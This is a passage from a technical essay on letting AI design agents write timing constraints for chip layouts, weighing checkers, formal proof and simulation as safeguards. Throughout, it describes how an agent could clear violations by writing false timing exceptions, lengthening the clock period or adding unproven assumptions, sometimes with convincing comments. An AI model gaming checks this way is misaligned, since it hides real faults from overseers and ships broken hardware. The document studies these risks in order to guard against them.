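Runtime rose by a factor of six to sixteen, and slack barely changed or got worse. Jeong and colleagues also tried four ways of selecting only the most useful exceptions. The best one improved the AES circuit's WNS by 12 ps, which they consider hard to distinguish from the tools' normal variation between runs.

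Most of these exceptions did nothing because the false paths shared gates with slower real paths, and the tools had to speed up those gates anyway. An exception saves effort only where no slower real path uses the same gates.

An agent therefore needs permission to declare only the few false paths that prevent timing closure. Without an exception for the small multiplier, for example, the agent has to save 0.78 ns unnecessarily.

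Jeong and colleagues recommend short exceptions without `-through` points, but this can conflict with accuracy. The false path through the two multiplexers, for example, needs both of its `-through` points, and an agent that learns from optimisation results alone would tend to write the broader exception without them. Tools have changed a great deal since 2010 and the exact effects probably no longer hold, but Guo and colleagues' threefold slowdown in OpenSTA suggests that large numbers of exceptions still slow the tools down considerably.

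One finding does favour an agent. Slack after synthesis was a poor guide to slack after placement, while the later stages agreed better with each other. Engineers therefore can't tell which timing exceptions are worth having until partway through the flow. An agent that reruns the flow can revisit the exceptions each time, which few engineers would have the patience to do by hand.

### An agent responsible for the whole design

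Design Conductor, which handled both the RTL and the layout of its processor, worked under something close to this arrangement. It used OpenROAD's flow scripts and ran for about 12 hours. The resulting clock speed of 1.48 GHz was 7.5% below the 1.6 GHz in its 219-word brief.

That shortfall should be judged against the brief, which requires at most 1.5 cycles per instruction but only asks the agent to "aim for" 1.6 GHz. The overall goal is the score on CoreMark, a standard processor benchmark. The agent built some versions that lose one cycle on a taken branch and others that lose two, and carried each through to a finished layout. It preferred the one-cycle version, although it has a longer critical path. A 1.6 GHz processor that did more than 7.5% less work per cycle would have had a lower CoreMark score than this version, so the slower clock may have been a sensible choice. Krishna and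 colleagues write that the agent expected the one-cycle design to reach the clock target. They stopped the run after a certain number of tokens.

An agent in this position could have claimed 1.6 GHz by exempting the slowest paths, but the published result shows that the design missed that speed. This is mildly encouraging, but it is a single project, described by the company that built the agent, and it is weak evidence of what other agents would do under more pressure.

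The 1.48 GHz figure is also only as reliable as the constraint file behind it. Anyone who rebuilds the layout from the company's scripts should first check the clock period, the port delays and any timing exceptions. A multicycle exception inside the multiplier would need explaining, because the agent divided the multiplier into four balanced pipeline stages, and a path through one stage normally gets one clock cycle.

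The project also shows why feedback from the tools may not correct a wrong constraint. Krishna and colleagues describe the agent treating Verilog like ordinary sequential code and once concluding that fewer dependent lines would mean a shorter critical path. The timing report exposed the mistake because the circuit was no faster. If the agent had written a multicycle exception based on the same misreading of the RTL, the next report would have shown the violation gone, and the agent would have had no reason to reconsider.

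Following their advice to make requirements tight and measurable may partly solve this. A brief could state the clock period and port delays as fixed numbers, require the agent to list every exception with the paths it covers, and ask for the number of unconstrained endpoints in the final report, all of which a script can check.

*Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), which describes the second version of the system, reports that verification and timing closure used the most tokens, measured by cost. The agent sometimes aimed for too high a clock frequency. A clock period shorter than the design needs creates violations that nobody needs to repair, so an agent that chooses constraints can waste effort as well as hide faults. The agent also proposed complicated RTL changes for problems that a simple edit to a layout script would have solved.

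Human review was the main bottleneck, and the only remedy found was for the designers to think through the key targets for power, performance and area at the start. This favours delegating constraints, because having a person approve every line would slow the project further. But people with too little time to review the design are also unlikely to read a long list of new exceptions carefully.

### How accurate generated constraints are

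Several systems already write or tune constraints, and their evaluations mostly measure something other than whether the constraints are true.

The clearest example is TimingLLM, which fills in constraint templates from a library of 234 patterns. Elsayed reports how well it identifies the cause of a violation as an F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found. The score is 100% for multicycle paths and for crossings between clocks, 70% for missing constraints and 24% for hold violations.

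The perfect score on multicycle paths is less reassuring than it looks, because the system reads timing reports, which give the delays along a path but don't show the enable that would give it two cycles. A violation's resemblance to earlier multicycle cases is a useful hint, but someone still has to look at the RTL. The results by design type raise the same doubt. The fixes reduced the WNS violation by 62% in signal-processing designs and by 49% in AI accelerators, where Elsayed says complex memory patterns may need RTL changes. If some of those violations came from slow circuits, a constraint could only have hidden them.

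*Memorization, Retrieval, and Reasoning in LLM-Driven EDA*, a later study of the same system, found that memorised patterns account for about 68% of correct diagnoses on common types of violation. Looking up stored examples helped most on rare types, where it recovered 29 points of F1. On problems that combined several constraints, prompting the model to reason step by step raised the rate of successful fixes by 31% over lookup alone. Basing a timing exception on a memorised pattern is as risky as basing it on a stored one, since the enables may differ.

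*ASIC-Agent* (Allam, Mansour and Shalan, 2025) describes a system in which one agent writes the configuration file for OpenLane, an open-source flow that turns RTL into a layout. The agent runs the flow, reads the timing, power and area, and adjusts the settings until the design meets its constraints. OpenLane's configuration file also contains the clock period.

For tasks of this kind, Allam and colleagues list two milestones, a configuration file and a finished layout, and a language model awards the points. A configuration that sets a 100 ns clock period for a block that needs 10 ns could reach both. The milestones are reasonable for a benchmark meant to find out whether agents can operate the flow at all, but they don't test whether the agent chose the right constraints.

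Direct measurements of whether generated constraints are correct are rare. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026), a survey of 115 systems, lists one open benchmark for generating SDC files, SDCBench. It has 22 designs, and a system has to write the constraints from the specification, the RTL and a testbench (the program that drives the design in simulation). The survey reports that LLM4SDC, the system published with the benchmark, scored about 1.00 for syntactic correctness, 0.93 for semantic fidelity and 0.67 for false-path accuracy.

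The order of these scores is unsurprising, because correct syntax only requires the right form and a clock period can often come straight from the specification, while identifying a false path requires understanding what the circuit does. If the same accuracy held for a file that needed 300 false paths, about 100 of them would be wrong or missing, and a syntax check would find none of these errors. It matters how many are wrong rather than missing, because the wrong ones are far more dangerous. Newer models may well score higher, but the test used only 22 designs, so even a perfect score would leave room for a fair number of errors in practice.

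The survey also notes, more generally, that the value of a generated file as evidence about a design depends on whether the specification or reference behind it is independent of the generator. If an agent writes both the RTL and the constraints from the same misunderstanding of the specification, they will agree with each other.

Conventional software can generate constraints too. Siemens' *constraints builder* produces SDC files for any operating mode and any level of the design hierarchy, and lets designers review and change them in a spreadsheet. Siemens calls the results "correct-by-construction", which is a vendor's claim rather than a measured result.

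### Processors tested on an FPGA board

An agent can get evidence that doesn't depend on the constraint file by measuring a physical circuit. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026) describes agents that load their processor designs onto an FPGA board and use the measurements to decide what to do next. A person set the goals, proposed directions, approved work and decided when to stop. The agents wrote the RTL and did the detailed design, analysis and verification.

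They began with a simple processor that completes each instruction in one cycle and ended with one that can handle three instructions at a time and execute them out of order. The final processor runs at 130 MHz with a setup slack of +0.003 ns and a hold slack of +0.035 ns. Its clock period is 7.68 ns, so the setup margin is 0.04% of the cycle.

A change to how the processor handles register moves left a setup slack of −0.291 ns. The agent in charge, working under a person's supervision, cleared the violation by changing the circuit. It asked for a new structure that kept some of the data outside the instruction queue, and the final processor met timing. Itoh and Kadomoto report the slacks but don't list the timing exceptions behind them, so the example doesn't show how the agents handle constraints.

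The board was most useful for revealing a loss of performance. One candidate, which had a new branch predictor, used fewer cycles than its predecessor in a short test of ten CoreMark iterations. On the board, over 8,000 iterations, it used 9.98% more. Later analysis found that the processor became permanently slower at iteration 238 because a predictor for memory loads had become stuck. A timing report could not have shown this, since STA doesn't count how many cycles a program takes. RTL simulation gave the same cycle count, but more than three hours later. For the final processor, the full CoreMark test took 24.5 minutes on the board, including building the layout, and 3.91 hours in simulation.

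Running the design on a board can also expose a wrong timing exception, which ordinary RTL simulation can't do. The clock edge arrives at the same time regardless of the constraint file. If a late signal corrupts a value, the program may crash or print the wrong checksum.

How likely this is depends on how late the signal is. Suppose a board's delays are 15% shorter than the pessimistic ones in the timing analysis. The example path then delivers its signal after 0.85 ns instead of 1.00 ns, before the deadline of 0.95 ns, and the board works despite a reported slack of −0.10 ns. Now suppose a false two-cycle exception has let the tools slow the path until the signal arrives at 1.90 ns in the analysis. On the board it arrives at about 1.62 ns, too late for the edge at 1.00 ns. Testing on the board would therefore probably reveal the second error but not the first.

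A clean board run covers only one device at one temperature and one supply voltage. Another copy of the chip may be slower, and the tested one may fail on a hot day. The run also tests only the paths the program exercises. A slow path in the division logic will not fail if the program never divides, and a slow path that only certain operands exercise will not fail unless those operands occur. Itoh and Kadomoto require two independent board runs and a matching full-length simulation before they accept a design. This makes a chance result less likely, but the second run repeats the same program, so it exercises mostly the same paths.

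### Exceptions with reasons that a program can check

An obvious objection to write access is that skill in writing constraints doesn't make an agent honest or careful. A model that understands enables and synchronisers well enough to write a valid exception can also write a false one in the same style, with a convincing comment. As models improve, they will make fewer clumsy mistakes, and the ones that remain may be harder to spot.

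Supporters of write access can answer that nobody has to rely on how convincing an exception sounds. The agent can attach a reason that a separate program tests:

```
# CLAIM:  src_reg to dst_reg has two cycles
# REASON: both registers load only when en is 1,
#         and en is never 1 in two consecutive cycles
# SCOPE:  1 start point, 1 end point
set_multicycle_path 2 -setup -from [get_cells src_reg] -to [get_cells dst_reg]
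set_multicycle_path 1 -hold  -from [get_cells src_reg] -to [get_cells dst_reg]
```

The checker can test each part of this record. It can confirm that `en` controls both registers. It can look for two consecutive cycles in which `en` is 1, using either simulation or formal proof, which examines every possible sequence of inputs. It can also use the timing tool to count the paths the lines select and compare that count with the stated scope.

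One clear advantage of this arrangement over a protected file is that the checker can repeat these tests after every RTL edit. If someone later removes the enable, an exception with a stored reason would fail its next check, and the one-cycle rule would apply again.

Even an imperfect checker can considerably reduce the share of kept edits that are wrong. In the earlier example, eight of the 19 edits that the design loop kept were wrong exceptions. If a checker rejects seven of those eight and none of the valid edits, the loop keeps 12 edits, of which one is wrong, and the share falls from 42% to about 8%.

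The reply has two weaknesses. First, a reason can be true but insufficient. The enable may behave as the agent says while a reset also changes `src` in the cycles between. The checker would then confirm the statement about `en` and approve a wrong exception. To avoid this, the checker has to derive what the exception requires from the selected paths and use the agent's explanation only as a hint about where to look.

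Second, the reasons for some constraints lie outside the circuit. The agent can quote the line of the specification that sets the clock period, and a program can confirm that the line exists. But if the agent says that software writes a configuration register only at power-up, the RTL can't confirm it, and the software may not exist yet. This is a reason to divide the constraint file, with the agent writing the exceptions and generated clocks that describe its own RTL, and people keeping control of the clock period, the port delays and any assumptions about software.

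An agent that controls the RTL can sometimes turn such a promise into a property of the circuit. For the configuration register, it could add a lock bit that blocks further writes until the next reset, and keep the logic that uses the register from running until the lock is set. The checker could then test the reason in the RTL. This would add one register and a few gates.

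## The case for formal proof of every exception

A checker that only tests an agent's stated reason for an exception can approve the exception when the reason is true but insufficient. Formal proof avoids this by ignoring the reason. A program works out from the exception and the RTL what the circuit must never do, then tries to show that no sequence of inputs could make the circuit do it.

On this view, an exception has to pass the same test whether it was written by a design agent, an experienced engineer or an outside supplier. Suppliers matter because large chips combine blocks from many sources, each with its own constraint file. Drawing on work at Intel, *Shift-Left on Timing Constraints Verification* (Vineeth B, Sachan and Jain) points out that nothing guarantees these constraints still hold once the blocks share a chip.

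Proof also gives an agent feedback that it can't get from a timing report. A failed proof produces a counter-example, a specific sequence of inputs and register values that breaks the exception. Anyone can replay it in simulation without having to trust the program that found it.

### Checking names, paths and clocks

The tool starts with structural checks, which cover how the circuit is connected but not what it computes. It matches every name in the constraint file to an object in the RTL, checks that a clock reaches the registers, and looks for a path between the start and end points. Names often differ between the RTL and the synthesised gates, so engineers may have to supply a file that maps one set to the other.

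These checks take little effort and can find a lot. *A Faster and Efficient Timing Constraint Verification Methodology for GFX SOCs*, an earlier paper by Vineeth B and Sachan on an Intel graphics chip, lists 2,450 problems that engineers fixed at this stage. Only five were syntax errors. Seven were wires that behaved like clocks but had no clock defined on them, and 16 were false paths between clocks that came from the same master. Another 2,400 were crossings between clocks that the file declared exclusive, although the clocks also met elsewhere in the chip. One clock-group line can cover many crossings, so the number of separate mistakes was probably much smaller.

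A false path from `src` to `dst` would pass all of these checks because the names match, one clock reaches both registers, and a path connects them. The tool has to examine the logic to reject the exception.

### Proving a false path

Declaring a path false requires proof that a change at its start can never affect its end. The Synopsys patent *Apparatus and method thereof for hybrid timing exception verification* gives a small circuit in which a signal F passes through an AND gate, whose other input is X, and then an OR gate, whose other input is Y, before reaching a register. A change in F gets through the AND gate only when X is 1, and through the OR gate only when Y is 0. The path is therefore false if X = 1 and Y = 0 never occur together when F changes.

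The tool collects such conditions along the path and gives them to a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. If no such values exist, the path is false. *TimingCamouflage+* (2020), a paper on protecting circuits from attackers, checks false paths this way. Its example path is false because it requires a signal v₂ to be both 1 and 0. The path through the two multiplexers is false for the same reason, because `sel` would have to be 0 at the first and 1 at the second.

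Sometimes the gates alone aren't enough to prove a path false. Suppose the two multiplexers have separate select signals, `sel1` and `sel2`, and a controller never sets `sel1` to 0 while `sel2` is 1. A solver that looks only at the multiplexers will still find that combination. To prove the path false, the tool also has to show that the controller's registers can never produce it. The proof has to cover all the states the circuit can get into from reset, called reachable states, but no others.

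If an exception covers every path between two registers, the condition has a compact form. Let f(s, r, i) be the value that the destination will capture, where s is the source bit, r stands for the other registers and i for the inputs. The proof has to show that

f(0, r, i) ⊕ f(1, r, i) = 0

for every reachable state and every allowed input. The symbol ⊕ means exclusive or, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ. Synopsys' *Method for modeling and verifying timing exceptions* (2010), another patent, describes a test of this kind.

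The formula compares settled values, so it can miss a glitch. Consider this circuit:

```
assign y = (s & a) | (~s & a);
```

When `a` is 1, `y` is 1 whatever `s` is, so the exclusive or is 0 and the path from `s` looks false. But when `s` falls, the left half can drop to 0 before the right half rises to 1, making `y` briefly 0. If `s` arrives late, the register may capture that 0. A synthesis tool would normally simplify this circuit to `y = a`, but the same effect can occur in logic it doesn't simplify.

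*System and Method for Verification and Generation of Timing Exceptions* (Muller-Brahms, 2008) describes a stricter test. The test replaces the late signal with X, an unknown value, and checks whether X can reach the destination. An AND gate with X on one input outputs 0 if the other input is 0 and X if the other input is 1. In the glitch example, both halves become X when `a` is 1, so X reaches `y` and the exception fails. In the two-multiplexer circuit, X never gets past the second multiplexer, so the exception passes.

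The result can also depend on how synthesis builds the logic. McLellan warns that some paths are false in only one implementation, so a proof on the RTL may have to be repeated on the gate-level netlist.

### Exceptions that are valid only separately

Muller-Brahms also shows that two false paths can each be valid alone and wrong together. A smaller circuit than his has the same property:

```
assign z = (a & b) | (a | b);
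```

Suppose the AND gate on the left receives `a` and `b` over slow wires, while the rest of the circuit is fast. If either signal is 1, the fast part sets `z` to 1 regardless of the AND gate's output. The risky case is when both signals fall from 1 to 0.

| Slow path declared false | Inputs of the AND gate at capture | Captured `z` |
|---|---|---|
| From `a` only | 1 (late), 0 | 0, correct |
| From `b` only | 0, 1 (late) | 0, correct |
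| From both | 1 (late), 1 (late) | 1, wrong |

A single 0 that arrives on time is enough to hold the AND gate's output at 0, so either path may be late but not both. A design agent that adds exceptions one at a time could easily end up allowing both to be late. If the tool proves each new exception without considering the earlier ones, both exceptions pass and the circuit fails.

The remedy is to test all the exceptions together. Muller-Brahms adds a switch for each group of exceptions. When the switch is on, it replaces the signals at the start of that group's paths with X, an unknown value. If the circuit still behaves correctly with every switch on, the whole set is valid. If it doesn't, turning switches off shows which exceptions conflict.

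### Proving a two-cycle path

A two-cycle path needs both a proof and a timing check. The proof has to show that in the cycle after the source changes, the destination never captures a value that depends on it. STA then checks that the signal arrives within two cycles.

In the enable circuit from the discussion of multicycle paths, `pre_en` inverts itself every cycle and `en` copies it one cycle later. Both `src` and `dst` load only when `en` is 1. The proof takes three steps:

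1. For `en` to be 1 in two consecutive cycles, `pre_en` and `en` would both have to be 1 in the first of them.
2. To get into that state, `pre_en` would have to be 0 in the cycle before, so that inverting it gives 1. It would also have to be 1, so that `en` copies a 1. This is impossible, and both registers start at 0.
3. So when `src` changes, `en` is 0 at the next edge and `dst` keeps its old value.

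A tool that ignored which states the circuit can reach would reject this exception. It could start with both registers at 1, a state the circuit can never be in, and find that `en` stays at 1 for another cycle. According to D'Silva and Kroening's *Fixed Points in Multi−Cycle Path Detection* (2015), most methods for finding multicycle paths ignore reachability so that they can handle larger circuits.

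Two registers can also have both one-cycle and two-cycle paths between them. In another of Muller-Brahms's circuits, a register `c` alternately stores the sum and the product of `a` and `b`. A mode bit switches every cycle, and `a` and `b` can change only when the bit is 1. In the next cycle the bit is 0 and `c` stores the sum, so the adder has one cycle. The register stores the product a cycle later, so the multiplier has two. The proof succeeds for an exception that names the multiplier, but it would fail for one that named only the registers.

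### A counter-example for an early enable

Suppose someone adds an input called `urgent` to the enable circuit, so that the block can respond faster:

```
en <= pre_en | urgent;
```

The constraint file still gives the path two cycles. The tool repeats the proof and finds the following sequence of values, taken just before each clock edge.

| Clock edge (ns) | `pre_en` | `en` | `urgent` | `src` | What happens at the edge |
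|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Neither data register loads |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | `src` changes to 7 and `en` stays at 1 |
| 2.00 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 | `dst` captures `f(7)` |

Because of `urgent`, `en` is 1 at 2.00 ns, so `dst` captures its input one cycle early instead of at 3.00 ns. The timing exception lets `f(7)` arrive as late as 2.90 ns, so `dst` may store a wrong value even though the timing report shows positive slack.

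The trace also points to possible repairs. The agent could remove the exception and speed up the logic, or change the RTL so that `urgent` has no effect in the cycle when `src` loads. It could also tell the tool that `urgent` is always 0, which would make the proof succeed without changing the circuit.

### What stops a proof

One obstacle is the number of states a design can have. A block with 300 one-bit registers has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Tools don't visit them one by one, and many proofs need only a few registers, as the enable proof needed only `pre_en` and `en`. But if the enable depends on a processor's instruction decoder and several counters, the tool may run out of time or memory. Semiconductor Engineering's article on SpyGlass Constraints, a commercial checker, describes formal analysis as thorough for single blocks but warns that it may not scale to paths that cross a large chip.

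One way engineers can shorten the search is to let it start from any state, reachable or not. A pass still proves that the exception is valid, but the tool may also reject valid exceptions. Adding earlier cycles to the model removes some of these false alarms. In the enable circuit, adding one earlier cycle rules out the state with both registers at 1.

A formal tool can start from reset and search only a limited number of cycles. Suppose a 16-bit counter raises `urgent` once every 65,536 cycles. A search of the first 100 cycles finds nothing wrong, so the exception appears valid. This is a bounded proof, and a constraint checker should never report it as a full one. *Tackling the complexity problem in control and datapath designs with formal verification*, a conference presentation, lists the coverage of bounded proofs among its criteria for accepting formal results.

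Another obstacle is that some exceptions depend on information that isn't in the RTL. If software writes a configuration register only at power-up, the tool still produces a counter-example in which software changes the register during operation. This behavior is possible in the RTL, but it may never occur in the product. EEJournal's *Taking Exception* distinguishes between exceptions that follow from the design and those that follow from the designer's intent. A tool can prove the second kind only if someone writes the intent down.

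Asynchronous crossings need a different check from a proof of the false-path condition. In the serial-port circuit, `flag` is supposed to affect `meta`, and the synchroniser makes the exception legitimate. A useful check would confirm that the synchroniser is there and that the rest of the circuit reads only `safe`. Vineeth B and colleagues therefore leave exceptions between asynchronous clocks out of the proof.

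These gaps are the main objection to proving every exception. Synopsys claims in its patent on hybrid verification that multicycle paths can generally be proved but most false paths can't. It puts the false alarms from purely formal checking at "close to 100%" and says this is why designers had generally not adopted the method. The patent promotes an alternative that adds simulation, so the figure deserves some suspicion. Still, a formal tool that has no information about static signals or test modes will reject many valid exceptions.

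### Assumptions can prove a false exception

Engineers fill these gaps with assumptions. For the `urgent` example, the line might be:

```
assume property (@(posedge clk) !urgent);
```

The tool now checks only sequences in which `urgent` stays at 0, and the two-cycle exception passes. This result is valid if `urgent` comes from a debugging port that is disconnected in the finished product. But if the neighbouring block raises `urgent` in normal operation, the proof omits sequences that occur in the real circuit.

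An agent that can edit the assumptions therefore has almost as much freedom as one that can edit the constraints. In the flow that Vineeth B and colleagues describe, an exception passes if its path starts at a signal on the list of static signals or ends at a cell on the list of synchronisers. Adding `src` to the first list or the cell behind `dst` to the second would make the example's false-path exception pass without any analysis of the logic between `src` and `dst`.

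Assumptions can also contradict each other. Suppose one file assumes that `urgent` is always 0 and another assumes that it is 1 at least once every eight cycles. No sequence of inputs satisfies both, so the tool has nothing to examine and every exception passes. The checker can catch this by looking for at least one allowed sequence in which the source register changes, and the proof is worthless if it finds none.

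Assumptions need the same protection as the constraints, but they are often easier to test. Engelhardt notes in *Assertion Based Formal Debugging During RTL Development* that simulators also evaluate `assume` statements, so a simulation in which `urgent` rises would expose the false assumption. Once the neighbouring block exists, the tool can try to prove that this block never raises `urgent`. The first block's assumption about its inputs then becomes a requirement on its neighbour.

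In *Veri-Sure* (2026), language-model agents write RTL, and the system derives the properties to prove from a machine-written summary of the specification. Because that summary may be wrong, the system uses the proofs only to guide debugging and accepts a design only if it passes a trusted reference testbench. An agent proving a timing exception has less choice about what to prove, because the selected paths determine the required condition, but any assumptions the agent adds are as doubtful as such a summary.

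### Intel's results on a large chip

Vineeth B and colleagues, who verified the multicycle exceptions of a system-on-chip (a chip that combines processors, memory and many other blocks), provide the most detailed figures on formal proof of exceptions in practice. In their conference poster, they report that the chip's constraint file had more than 500,000 false paths and 15,000 multicycle paths. In the full paper, they report 20,000 multicycle paths, the same number that Vineeth B and Sachan give for the graphics chip in the earlier paper.

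The first run produced 508,999 assertions, which are checks that a simulator can evaluate while the design runs. The tool writes them for exceptions it can't prove, often many for one exception. Most of the assertions disappeared once engineers supplied information that the RTL lacked.

| Information added | Assertions left | Reduction at this step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 508,999 | |
| List of synchroniser cells | 506,554 | 2,445 |
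| Allowed values on input ports | 455,080 | 51,474 |
| Asynchronous resets held inactive | 269,077 | 186,003 |
| Constraints from the analysis of clock crossings | 135,435 | 133,642 |
| More static signals, found through simulation | 130,491 | 4,944 |

The number of failures fell by 74%, so most of the original failures came from missing information rather than wrong exceptions. But every row after the first adds an assumption that the tool doesn't prove. The largest reduction came from assuming that asynchronous resets never fire. This is reasonable for a reset used only at power-up, but the proofs then don't cover a reset that fires while the block is running, which can break a two-cycle exception.

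The final results for the multicycle exceptions were:

| Result | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 66.17% | The tool proved the exception under the assumptions |
| Failed | 12.40% | The tool could not prove it |
| No path | 18.18% | It found no valid start or end point, or no usable path between them |
| Skipped | 2.85% | For example, the clocks were asynchronous or the path began at an input port |
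| Waived | 0.40% | Engineers accepted it as a case that the logic cannot prove |

The paper's text gives the failure rate as 27.02%, but its table gives 12.40%, which is more likely to be right because the table's five shares add up to 100%. The higher figure may come from the earlier paper, in which 5,879 of 21,743 multicycle paths (about 27%) failed.

The pass rate is the best published support for formal proof. With 15,000 exceptions, a 66.17% pass rate means that nobody has to examine about 9,900 of them line by line, as long as the assumptions are right. The exceptions with no path are harmless for now, but a later RTL edit could create a path that they match, so deleting them would be safer.

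An exception can fail formal proof and still be correct, because the tool may lack an assumption, start from an unreachable state or reach its limits. The engineers therefore exported the failures for normal operation to simulation, leaving out the circuitry for testing and debugging the chip. That left 4,588 assertions, of which 1,385 passed, 154 failed and 3,049 were never exercised. All 154 failures came from seven multicycle exceptions, which the engineers corrected.

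In the earlier paper, few failures were real mistakes. Only 72 of the 5,879 failed exceptions concerned normal operation, and seven of those (about 10%) proved wrong. Both papers report the same 154 failed assertions and seven wrong exceptions, so they probably describe the same chip at different stages and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

Each of the seven wrong exceptions, out of 15,000, could have let a real path miss its deadline unnoticed. The true number could be higher. Vineeth B and colleagues claim to have found all the incorrect timing exceptions, but they left simulating test-related failures and verifying all false paths to future work. The study is therefore good evidence for proving multicycle paths, which made up less than 3% of the chip's exceptions, but almost none for proving false paths.

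The exceptions also came mostly from engineers who had no reason to deceive the checker. An agent under pressure to clear violations might produce a much higher share of invalid ones. Formal proof should catch these more reliably than review does, because a persuasive comment can't make an invalid exception pass.

### Commercial tools since 2009

Formal tools for timing exceptions are much older than design agents. In 2009, EEJournal described Real Intent's PureTime as the established product. PureTime had worked mainly on gates, and version 3.2 added RTL verification. A newer company, FishTail, sold Confirm to verify exceptions, Focus to generate them from the design, and Refocus to keep them up to date as names changed between RTL and gates.

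The boundary between what a tool infers from the design and what it asks the user can change. FishTail's Focus once generated multicycle paths between registers with unrelated clock rates. The company dropped this because the RTL didn't reliably show how the rates were related, and asking the user was easier.

By 2013, SpyGlass TXV was also available, and McLellan recommended it on SemiWiki. Synopsys acquired FishTail on 16 September 2022 (Synopsys, *Unifying Timing Constraints with FishTail Design Automation*, 2022) and now sells its technology as Timing Constraints Manager (Synopsys, *Industry Leading Timing Constraints Signoff Solution*). Siemens (2025) announced an agreement to acquire Excellicon, whose products, it says, cover the writing, verification and formal validation of constraints. Siemens' simulator Questa One Sim also combines structural, formal and simulation checks, according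 to Verification Academy's *A Guide to SDC-based Timing Intent Verification with Questa One*.

The vendors' claims go well beyond Intel's results. Synopsys says its tool can verify the exceptions of a design with millions of gates overnight and without false alarms. Telang and colleagues, by contrast, say that FishTail's assertions require extensive manual review. Some of them work for Cadence, and their method uses Cadence's simulator, so neither side is neutral. Both sides treat false alarms as the main problem, and Synopsys writes that a tool that gives engineers too many warnings in effect sends them back to manual review.

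False alarms may matter less for an agent than they did for engineers in 2009. A person who gets 5,000 failures may stop reading after the first hundred, but an agent can examine every counter-example, propose the missing assumption and look for evidence in the RTL. Someone else still has to approve each assumption, but there are usually fewer assumptions than exceptions. In Intel's study, the synchroniser list, the port values and the reset settings each covered thousands of assertions.

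### Clock targets and port delays

Formal proof can't show that a clock period or port delay is right, because the RTL doesn't determine either number. Similarly, Siemens' *A method to eliminate the need for functional gate level simulations* says that rule-based constraint checkers "cannot validate the intention of the timing values".

The tool can prove the parts of a clock definition that describe the circuit, such as a division by two. It can also show that a selector never passes two clocks at once, and check a `set_case_analysis` line by proving that the signal is constant. It can't prove a clock uncertainty of 0.05 ns or, in most cases, a maximum delay of 1.10 ns, because these are statements about time rather than logic.

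Requiring proof of every exception would block the false path from `src` to `dst`, but an agent could still clear the same violation by lengthening the clock period. Supporters of proof therefore also need the fixed-constraint approach for clock periods, uncertainties and port delays, with the values taken from a specification that the agent can't edit.

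## The case for testing exceptions in simulation and on hardware

A formal tool rejects many valid exceptions because the RTL doesn't determine how software and neighbouring blocks will drive the circuit. Design teams can instead run the design as the product will use it and check whether each exception holds. They already have much of what they need to do this. A testbench that boots the processor, writes its configuration registers and sends realistic traffic through its ports contains the information that a user would have to give a formal tool. Synopsys makes this argument in its patent on hybrid verification to explain why simulation suits most false paths better than proof does.

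A timing exception that is correct in one design can be wrong in another. Altera's *SDC File Provided With Interlaken MegaCore Function* describes a constraint file, supplied with a ready-made communication block, that removed all timing checks between clocks. The file did no harm in Altera's example designs, but Altera warned that a customer's design using it might not work in hardware.

### Gate-level simulation

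The traditional test is gate-level simulation. Engineers take the netlist after layout, load a delay for every gate and wire, and run the testbench on the result. Jacob, Murali and colleagues at Samsung use it to check how synthesis, power circuitry, placement and routing have affected the design. The exceptions in the constraint file don't change when clock edges arrive in the simulation. If a signal changes within a register's setup and hold window, the simulator sets the register's output to X (unknown).

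The simulation needs delays from the layout, so it starts late. *Absolute GLS Verification*, a presentation by Mishra, Mahajan and Belwal of the chip maker Freescale, puts the wait for the delay file at about six weeks. The simulation is also slow because it has to follow every gate, so teams run few tests. *Enhancing SDC Verification in SoCs*, by Baek, Hong and colleagues, describes a Samsung block whose gate-level sign-off consisted of a single test that exercised one exception path, or 0.3% of the total.

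Gate-level simulation can also miss a wrong exception even when the test exercises the path. Suppose the path from `src` to `dst` has a wrong two-cycle exception. With a setup time of 0.05 ns and a hold time of 0.03 ns, the setup-and-hold window at the first capture edge runs from 0.95 to 1.03 ns.

| Arrival at `dst` (ns) | What `dst` stores at 1.00 ns | What the simulator reports |
|---|---|---|
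| 0.85 | The new value | Nothing |
| 1.00 | X | A timing violation |
| 1.60 | The old value | Nothing |

In the last case, `dst` stores the new value at 2.00 ns, a whole cycle late, but no signal changes near a clock edge, so the test fails only if it checks that value in that cycle. This case is the likely one when the tools built the layout with the wrong exception in place, because they may have slowed the path well past 1.03 ns. In the first case, the simulation passes with one set of delays, but a slower chip could fail.

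Mishra and colleagues avoid this by replacing the real delays with chosen ones. They set the clock network's delay to zero and adjust each multicycle path so that its signal arrives exactly one clock period after launch, inside the first window. The test passes if an enable stops the register from capturing at that edge; otherwise the register stores X. They give signals declared static a very long delay and clocks declared asynchronous different latencies. This needs no layout, so the team could start right after the first synthesis run. They report catching two bugs in the clock paths but don't say how many exceptions they tested.

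### Simulation that reads the constraint file

An RTL simulator can run the same kind of test without any gates. It works in four steps:

1. The simulator reads the constraint file and finds the registers at both ends of each exception.
2. When a source register changes, the simulator starts counting clock cycles.
3. Until the permitted number of cycles has passed, it treats the new value as not yet ready at the destination.
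4. If the destination register captures during that time, the simulator either reports an error that names the exception or stores X instead of the value.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Early Simulation Of Multi-Cycle Paths And False Paths* illustrates this with a multiplier that needs two cycles. Here is a version in which the designer forgot the enable on the result register:

```
always @(posedge clk) begin
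  if (en) begin        // en is high in every second cycle
    a <= next_a;
    b <= next_b;
  end
  product <= a * b;    // captures in every cycle
end
```

```
set_multicycle_path 2 -setup -from [get_cells {a_reg* b_reg*}] \
    -to [get_cells product_reg*]
```

Suppose `a` changes from 3 to 5 and `b` from 4 to 6 at 0.00 ns, and the product takes 1.68 ns to reach the result register.

| Clock edge (ns) | `product` in ordinary RTL simulation | `product` in constraint-aware simulation | `product` on the chip |
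|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.00 | 30 | X | Unpredictable |
| 2.00 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Ordinary RTL simulation models the multiplication with no delay, so `product` is never wrong and no test can fail. The constraint-aware simulator flags the capture at 1.00 ns. With the enable in place, `product` would keep its old value at that edge and the simulator would flag nothing.

An error message appears at every early capture, harmful or not, but an X causes a failure only if it reaches something the test checks. A register that reads `product` at 2.00 ns stores the X, while one that reads it at 3.00 ns stores 30 and the test passes. X injection therefore separates harmful early captures from harmless ones, if the test checks the right outputs.

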